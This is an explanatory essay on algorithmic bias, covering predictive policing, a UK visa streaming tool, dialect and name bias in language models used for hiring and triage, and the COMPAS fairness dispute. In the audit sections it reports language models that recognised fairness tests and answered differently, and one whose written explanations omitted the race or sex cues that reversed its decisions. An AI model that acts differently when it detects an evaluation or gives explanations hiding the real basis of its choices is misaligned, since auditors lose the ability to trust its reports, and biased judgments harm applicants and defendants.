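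Reporting also depends on how the police behave. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research in which people's willingness to report depended more on whether they thought the police were just than on whether they thought them effective. According to a study Isaac cites, minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after officers there beat a man named Frank Jude. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce reports from an area while increasing the offences that officers discover there.

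*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas. An auditor can start with areas whose profiles are unusual, but the method does not estimate how much crime is missing from the data.

### Predictive policing in use

Before police forces bought predictive software, they used simpler crime maps to send patrols to "hot spots". *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches over 300 simulated days in Baltimore, where the police began using predictive tools around 2018. Both produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of eight set-ups, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods.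 But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some set-ups, the surplus patrols went to white neighbourhoods. The simulation treated the city's recorded crimes as all the crime there was, so it could not reveal any bias already in those records.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), produced with the news outlet Gizmodo, analysed more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had sent to dozens of US law enforcement agencies. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict a crime there. The deputy police chief in Elgin, where police had stopped using the software, called it "policing bias-by-proxy". The disparity is well documented, but nobody can tell how much of it was error without knowing about the crimes that went unrecorded.

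Predictive policing still has supporters. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* calls it a natural extension of hot spots policing, which has strong evidence behind it, though it describes the results of some applications as mixed. Semsar and colleagues write that Baltimore's police have increased their use of AI tools, and that the city adopted predictive policing without first evaluating its likely long-term effects. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban covers predictions about individuals, so it largely does not affect systems that map crime risk by place.

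### Visa refusals by nationality

A police patrol can add an offence to the records only if it finds one, but a visa official creates a record by refusing an application. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applicants red, yellow or green. Computer Weekly (2020) reported that the ministry admitted keeping a list of riskier countries but would not name them.

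Suppose applicants from two countries are equally well qualified, but those from one country are rated red and those from the other green. A red rating makes officials more suspicious, so they refuse 20% of the red applicants and 10% of the green ones. The ministry can then cite the higher refusal rate as grounds for keeping the first country on red. The refused applicants never get the chance to show that they would have obeyed the terms of their visas.

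The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, made this argument in a legal challenge. It said that the loop made the tool irrational, and that using nationality was direct race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 (Monckton Chambers, *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, 2020).

The government stopped using the tool on 7 August 2020, before the case was heard. Its lawyers had said in a letter of 3 August that the ministry would do so "pending a redesign", as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reported. According to EIN, an immigration law news site, the campaigners said this effectively conceded their claim. No court ruled on the claim, so the account of the loop remains the claimants' own.

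According to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, the interim process ignored nationality and sorted applicants by personal details such as evidence of previous travel. People the old tool had helped keep out would have had less travel to show.

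## Text as a historical record: language models

The models described so far learned from an institution's own files. When a recruiter pastes an application into a chatbot, the chatbot has none of that employer's past decisions to copy. But it runs on a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. That text is also a historical record, because it contains what people have written about one another.

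### Predicting the next word

Training on text works much like training on a table of applicants. The features are the words of a passage so far, and the target label is the word that comes next. Suppose the words "the nurse said that" appear ten times in the training text, followed nine times by "she" and once by "he". For each word, the software calculates a penalty and adjusts the model to make the average as small as possible:

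penalty = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that gives "she" and "he" 50% each has an average penalty of 0.69. If it gives "she" 90%, the average falls to 0.33, the lowest possible. The model therefore learns to give "she" 90%, whether that figure reflects who works as a nurse or what writers assume about nurses.

A model trained only in this way will readily continue a racist passage with more racist text, so developers add a second stage of training. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. Raters will mark down an answer that insults Black people. They are much less likely to object when a model gives an applicant three points out of five, even if it would have given four to the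 same application in another dialect, because they see only one version of the application.

The reward model can also be biased. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower ratings to text in African American English. It also reports that this dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, because the filters developers use to clean the data remove a disproportionate amount of it.

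### Word associations

Researchers were measuring what models pick up from text before chatbots existed. They studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, much like the embeddings of whole files that revealed applicants' gender to Isley and colleagues. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, examined embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. They calculated how strongly each occupation was associated with women:

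association = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) ÷ standard deviation of all these similarities

Caliskan and colleagues scored occupations by how much more closely word embeddings associated their names with female words, such as "she" and "daughter", than with male words, such as "he" and "son". Across 50 occupations, they found a correlation of 0.90 between this score and the percentage of US workers in the occupation who were women. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found a weaker correlation, 0.57, for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared embeddings from different decades with the workforce of the time, and found that a given score corresponded to about the same share of women in each decade.

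Caliskan and colleagues also tested first names from a field experiment in which employers had invited 50% more applicants with typically White names than applicants with typically Black names and identical résumés. In the embeddings, the White names were closer to pleasant words such as "friend" and "honest", by about 1.5 standard deviations. The occupation scores describe the workforce fairly accurately, but the name scores have no such basis, since people called Jamal are no less pleasant than people called Greg. Even the accurate scores are a poor basis for judging individuals, because knowing that few electricians are women does not help an employer judge whether a particular woman can wire a house.

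### Judging people by their dialect

Unlike word embeddings, language models can generate judgments about people. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether these judgments depend on a person's dialect. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and their translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "am" instead of "be".

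The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says … tends to be", and compared the probabilities of possible next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy", for the two dialects. Like Collier's test at St George's, this changes only one thing, in this case dialect, and the prompt never mentions race. Because people who write in different dialects often write about different topics, the researchers also ran the test on unpaired tweets and combined the results.

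The researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Separately, they asked the models openly about African Americans. The table shows the five adjectives most strongly associated with each kind of prompt. It includes GPT-3, GPT-3.5's predecessor, which was not trained on human preferences.

| Model | Prompt names African Americans | Prompt contains African American English |
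|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the open adjectives improved from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The hidden ones changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that preference training teaches models to conceal racism but does not remove it. "Conceal" is a strong word for a process in which raters never saw the problem, and the two models may also have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison fits the idea that this training mainly corrects what raters can see. Larger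 models processed the dialect better than smaller ones but had stronger hidden stereotypes.

Across the models, the occupations least associated with African American English included psychologist, professor and economist, and the most associated included cook, soldier and guard. There were many exceptions, and the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in job prestige. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures do not predict real sentences, because courts do not decide cases on a tweet, but they show that the association can affect the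 models' decisions as well as the adjectives they choose.

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models rate any non-standard writing badly. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English could adequately explain the results. Eight features of African American English, such as using "ain't" or leaving out "is", each produced the stereotypes on its own.

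### The dialect test on newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) reports a similar test of 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, run between January and March 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about the same short texts in both dialects. On average, the models judged the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often when the text was in African American English. All 19 models showed a gap in the same direction, and it was statistically significant in 14 of them.

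The largest gap, 77 points, was in whether the text had a professional tone. That is weak evidence of a racial stereotype, because many people use "professional" partly to mean standard English. The 18-point gap in whether the writer was intelligent is harder to explain this way. The hireability figure comes from only 15 pairs of texts, into which Törnberg systematically inserted features of the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues found that more such features produced stronger stereotypes, so the gap may be smaller for people who use fewer of them.

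Törnberg also asked the same models about short biographies in which only the name changed. This time they rated people with Black names 3.1 points more hireable than people with White names, and people with Arab names 7.6 points more hireable. Yet they rated people with Black names 6 points less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and even overcorrected, the kind of bias that auditors check for most often, a lower hiring score for a Black name, while leaving other stereotypes alone. This would explain the pattern well, but the study did not compare models before and after corrective training.

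In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 to rate the paired tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gaps between dialects generally grew when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking candidates. In DeepSeek-V3 they grew by about half, but other versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase. Naming the dialect in the prompt often made the side-by-side ratings more unequal, which seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. But they had asked about African Americans as a group, while here the label described a tweet, and the people who rated models' answers in training may have taught them to be careful only about the group.

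African American English differs from standard English in both its racial associations and its prestige, so a penalty could come from either. To separate them, Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, added two varieties from Nigeria: Nigerian Standard English, which educated people use in formal settings, and Nigerian Pidgin, which many people dismiss as broken English. They wrote each of 260 sentences in all four varieties and measured how strongly ten open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) linked each version to words describing good or bad tenants, neighbours and roommates.

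All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English when the person was a prospective tenant, but worse as the relationship became closer. So prestige appears to matter separately from nationality or race. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, though two native speakers checked them. The study measured word probabilities rather than housing decisions.

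### Names on job applications

Most audits of hiring change the applicant's name instead of the dialect. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues obtained the applications of 801 people who wanted to teach in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each, with names and pronouns suggesting a man or a woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or White. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, gave a hiring score from 1 to 5 based on the résumé and interview transcript.

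The models generally scored women moderately higher than men, and the three minority groups moderately higher than White applicants. The pattern remained with GPT-3.5 when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination rules, gave it only the résumé, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a much larger audit, of 14 models. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of short, invented profiles for real job adverts and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The study also compared men's and women's names for 13 of the models. The table gives the difference in the share of "yes" answers for five models, in percentage points.

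| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White or male names. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points that economists measured among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest in favour of women, at 5.80 points.

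Gao and colleagues think that newer preference training first pushed models past equality and then, as the training matured, back towards equality. They did not test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from 2023. The Texas audit also complicates the explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured women and minorities there. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it very different tasks. In Texas, the model read long files and wrote a summary before scoring, whereas Gao and colleagues gave it a short profile and asked for one word. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the task as well as on the model's training.

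### How the test changes the result

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested the effect of the task directly. They gave models real résumés with changed names and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added Meta's name, a job location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Women also gained, though usually by less.

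The preference persisted after the researchers deleted the passages on Meta's page about welcoming people from all backgrounds. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning did not help detect the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, changing the name or other signs of race or sex reversed the decision on 63 résumés, and the model's explanations never mentioned either characteristic.

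Removing applicants' names would not have been enough to eliminate racial bias. When the researchers added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those of Georgetown and Emory. This preference shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other texts. Although the colleges differ in other ways, this suggests that the college was acting as a proxy for race.

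Realistic details, such as the wording of a job advert, can also produce a penalty. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied this wording for six models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, lowered the models' scores for female candidates. The effect was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Wording that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of candidates who were not White, with a larger effect of 0.65 to 0.76. The prompts stated each candidate's group, and the study found that this label was the main cause. The results may therefore not carry over to employers who send only a name and a CV.

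The format of the question may also explain the conflict. In an earlier study of charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro), changing only the applicant's name.

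The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names were within half a percentage point of each other. When the models rated applicants one at a time, they gave Black names 0.05 points more on a five-point scale, which could be a small real preference or chance.

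In side-by-side tests, the models always declared a tie when the four applications in a ranking were identical apart from the names. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when only the applicants' hobbies differed, so the ties are weak evidence about the effect of race. The researchers therefore mixed applications of different quality to hide the test's purpose. In these rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by about 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race the researchers could measure.

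A mistake in an audit can also make bias appear where there is none. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black names seemed to lower scores by 0.32 points. But the Black names had been on different, weaker applications, and the effect almost vanished when the researchers compared names on the same application.

This is the best evidence on models from 2026, but its prompts were deliberately minimal, and Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with prompts of that kind. An employer who adds company details and asks for the top tenth of applicants could get a different result. A model may also contain information about race even when its decisions are equal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 treated Black and White applicants about equally, but that researchers could reverse decisions by strengthening the models' internal signals of race.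 The method did not work reliably in Llama-3.1. The result also does not prove that those signals affect ordinary decisions, since the researchers had to amplify them.

### Emergency patients

In the medical part of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the five models 12 descriptions of emergency patients, repeating each with 40 different names that signalled race and sex. The models rated the patients' urgency, decided whether to escalate their care, and ranked them against one another. They escalated 36% of cases, with no significant difference between racial groups.

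To check that the test could detect discrimination, the researchers added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The analysis measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. In the real rankings, it could have missed a penalty of up to 0.23 places, over three times the largest one in the charitable-aid study. It was more sensitive for individual ratings, where it ruled out a preference as large as the one in that study. The researchers changed only the names, so the results don't show how the models would treat a patient who described the same symptoms in African American English.

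## Measuring unequal results: error rates, calibration and the dispute over COMPAS

The hiring audits compared how often a model favoured each group. When an institution knows how its cases turned out, it can also compare the mistakes a model made about each group. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. The best-known example is COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. American courts were still using it in 2025, according to *Algorithmic Bias as a Core Legal Dilemma* (Lendvai and Gosztonyi, 2025).

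### What each measure compares

Suppose a model flags some defendants as likely to reoffend. TP (true positives) is the number of flagged people who reoffend, and FP (false positives) is the number who don't. Among the people the model didn't flag, FN (false negatives) is the number who reoffend, and TN (true negatives) is the number who don't.

| Measure | Formula | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
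| Selection rate | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | The model flags our group more often. |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Those of us who stay out of trouble are more likely to get a flag. |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | The model overlooks more of the other group's reoffenders. |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | A flag is less reliable when it is on one of us. |

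Calibration applies to the score itself, before anyone chooses a cut-off for flagging people. In the notation of Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a score *S* is calibrated for groups *b* and *w* if, for every value *s*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group *b*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, group *w*)

*Y* is 1 if the person reoffends, so the equation means that people with the same score reoffend equally often in both groups. If this doesn't hold, the same score means a different risk for each group, as it did for women and men in Florida. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. A judge who treated every 7 alike would have overestimated the women's risk.

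Selection rates are the only measure here that does not depend on outcomes. US employment regulators compare them under the four-fifths rule. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates can be a sensible aim in hiring or admissions but are hard to justify when predicting crime.

### ProPublica and Northpointe

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The journalists obtained the scores of 11,757 people assessed before trial in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, then searched public records for later arrests. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor violations. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and its developer labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica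 treated medium and high scores as flagging a risk of reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

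Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score.

The company that developed COMPAS, then called Northpointe, looked at the bottom row. If COMPAS flagged a defendant, the chance of a new arrest was about the same for both races, so a judge could read the flag the same way for either. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Chouldechova confirmed that the scores were approximately calibrated by race.

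Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that, according to the company's own user guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Counting only high scores widened the gap, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

Another of ProPublica's replies is mistaken. ProPublica calculated that a flag multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and concluded that a flagged white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black one. Its own table shows that 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. The flag raised white defendants' odds by a larger factor, but their odds were lower to begin with.

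ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later record. This estimate is reliable only if its assumptions about how COMPAS uses those features are right, and the formula is secret. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tried to infer parts of the formula from public data. Its results contradict some of ProPublica's claims about the formula and suggest that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed.

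Three years later an economist found an error in the data that both sides had used. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so they covered less than two years for anyone scored after 1 April 2014. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, shows that the journalists dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept the 998 who did. Without those 998, the share with a new arrest falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. PPV falls to 55% for Black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest. So ProPublica's main finding still holds, though a flag was less reliable than either side had thought.

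### Why both could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures were bound to conflict. If 500 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, a model that misses 35% of them flags the other 325. If its positive predictive value (PPV) is 60%, meaning that 60% of the people it flags will reoffend, it must also flag about 217 people who won't, which is 43% of the 500 non-reoffenders.

In a second group of 1,000 people, only 300 will reoffend. If the model again misses 35% of them, it flags 195 reoffenders. With the same PPV, it also flags 130 of the 700 people who won't reoffend, or 19%. The model finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, but people who won't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group.

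The general formula follows the same steps. If *p* is the base rate, the reoffenders whom the model flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the model also flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people who won't reoffend. Dividing by the share of the group who won't reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both be equal unless the flags are never wrong. In that case, PPV is 1 and the false positive rate is zero for both groups.

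Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, without any cut-off. They asked for calibration in each group and for two kinds of balance: reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't reoffend. Call these averages *H* and *L*. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of reoffenders, so:

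*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *L* = *p*

This can be rearranged as:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *L* ÷ (1 − *H*)

If *H* and *L* are the same in both groups, the base rates must be too, unless prediction is perfect. In that case, every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, so the right-hand side becomes 0 ÷ 0 and no longer determines the base rate. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the same score, but don't guarantee it. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's own estimates.

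Someone therefore has to decide which inequality matters more, and that depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical court that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend:

difference in average penalty = (maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

If a high score meant twelve months in custody and a low score meant none, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. Equal positive predictive value would not remove this difference. Where a high score leads to extra support instead, defendants who are wrongly flagged may benefit.

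Chouldechova calculates that COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants while keeping PPV equal across the two groups. She suggests that letting PPV differ may sometimes be better, since even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Every figure in the COMPAS dispute uses new arrests to measure reoffending. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have committed crimes without being caught. If the share of reoffenders who escape arrest differs between groups, a form of label bias, all the measures that use these outcomes can be misleading.

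Suppose 100 people in group A and 100 in group B all have a score of 40%, and police later arrest 40 from each group. The score looks perfectly calibrated. But if police catch four in five reoffenders in group A and only half in group B, then 50 people in group A reoffended and 80 in group B. A judge who relies on the score treats the two groups as equally risky, although group B is far more likely to reoffend. A score that gave the correct figures, 50% and 80%, would fail the calibration test because it would seem to exaggerate group B's risk by 40 points. The health score trained on cost similarly passed a calibration test that used cost as the outcome.

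In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) considered what it could mean for COMPAS if white defendants had reoffended as often as the records show for Black defendants, and the police had missed the additional reoffending. That adds about 295 unrecorded white reoffenders to ProPublica's original counts. Nobody knows what scores they would have had, so the table shows several possibilities.

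| Scores of the unrecorded white reoffenders | White FPR | White FNR | White PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None exist (as in the records) | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| All had low scores | 29% | 60% | 59% |
| Like other white defendants with no new arrest | 23% | 54% | 67% |
| Like white defendants with a new arrest | 16% | 48% | 77% |
| All were flagged | 5% | 37% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, for comparison* | *45%* | *28%* | *63%* |

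In this scenario the error rates are unequal even though the base rates are equal, which counts against the common reading of the impossibility result, that COMPAS's unequal error rates were a harmless by-product of unequal base rates. Both gaps in error rates remain in every row, and in most rows they are at least as large as in the records. Northpointe's defence is also weaker, because in the last three white rows a flagged white defendant is more likely to have reoffended than a flagged Black one, so the same flag stands for different risks.

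The scenario is an assumption, and how plausible it is depends on the crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reports that the racial make-up of offenders described by victims roughly matches that of people arrested, but it does not conclude from this that arrests are a reliable measure. Most recorded arrests are for less serious offences, and the COMPAS score in the main dispute predicted crime of any kind.

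### When groups differ in their spread of risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to comparing error rates even when the records are accurate. They argue that a fair rule detains everyone above the same level of risk:

cut-off = cost of detaining one person ÷ benefit of preventing one crime

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, the cut-off for detention is a 50% risk of reoffending. Suppose a court applies this cut-off and knows everyone's true risk. In group A, 100 people have a 60% risk and 100 have a 20% risk. In group B, 50 have a 60% risk and 150 have a 20% risk. The court detains 100 people from A, including 40 of the 120 in the group who would not have reoffended. It detains 50 from B, including 20 of the 140 who would not have reoffended. The false positive rates are 33% and 14%, although the court applied the same standard to everybody.

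Equal base rates would not solve this. If everyone in group B had a 40% risk, B's base rate would match A's, but the court would detain nobody from B, and B's false positive rate would be zero. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Discrimination shows up in how a court treats people close to the cut-off, but an error rate also averages in people far from it.

In the Broward County data, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had a new arrest for a violent offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel built their own model of this risk and supposed that courts should detain defendants whose risk is at least 25%. To equalise the false positive rates, a court would have to lower this cut-off to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument requires this order.) Some white defendants would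 then be jailed at a level of risk at which Black defendants would be released. Black residents could also be harmed, because more high-risk defendants would return to their neighbourhoods and victims of violent crime often know the offender.

A false positive rate can also improve while a group's treatment gets worse. Suppose police begin arresting many more Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them because their risk of violence is low. These arrests add defendants whom the tool correctly does not flag, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls.

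Corbett-Davies and Goel don't regard calibration as sufficient either. A lender that judges people only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy applicants from poor areas. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the paper, concludes that imposing the popular definitions of fairness typically leads to decisions that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that another available policy would serve all the relevant aims better.

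One reply is that courts have only an estimate of each person's true risk, and applying a single cut-off to a poor estimate does not treat equally risky people alike. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) measures how far a model departs from a single cut-off on true risk, and proves that, within a margin, greater accuracy reduces the departure. An inaccurate model necessarily departs from it to some degree. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat unequal error rates as proof of a double standard, but it doesn't show that COMPAS applied a single standard.

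Biased records create a second difficulty, because applying the same cut-off for risk of arrest to everyone may mean applying different cut-offs for risk of crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, and say that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, since these are thought to be less affected by bias.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that bias in arrest records undermines the claim that fairer models endanger the public. Estimates of that danger measure a model's errors against arrest records, so if the records exaggerate Black defendants' offending, a model that corrects for this will look less accurate than it is. They also report that models such as COMPAS worsen the racial bias in their training data. But they treat ProPublica's data as COMPAS's training data. Journalists compiled that data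 after the county had scored the defendants, and Northpointe's own data is secret, so the finding applies to the models Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained themselves, not to COMPAS.

Their argument about accuracy doesn't depend on this mistake, and it is a fair criticism of anyone who uses arrest records to measure how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. But without a record of who actually reoffended, they can't show that the corrected model predicts crime better either.

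## Whether an accurate prediction can still be wrongful discrimination

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument depends on the arrest records being wrong, and the question is harder when the records are accurate. Suppose a bank earns £1,000 on each loan a customer repays and loses £9,000 on each default, so it breaks even on borrowers with a 10% risk of default. For decades, employers kept Blues out of well-paid jobs. Blues therefore have smaller savings than Greens, and more of them default when they fall ill or lose work. The bank's model uses savings and income but not group membership, and its estimates are correct. The bank refuses everyone whose risk is above 10%, so it turns away 30% of Blues and 10% of Greens.

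Every default in the bank's records happened, so better data would not narrow the gap. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman separates this case from that of a manager who underrates women. Her *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020) argues that better data should make false records less of a problem, while accurate records of unjust treatment will remain. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (a law article, not the economics paper of almost the same name) argues that racial inequality in risk assessment stems from prediction itself, because every method of prediction uses the past to guess the future.

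### The economists' case for accuracy

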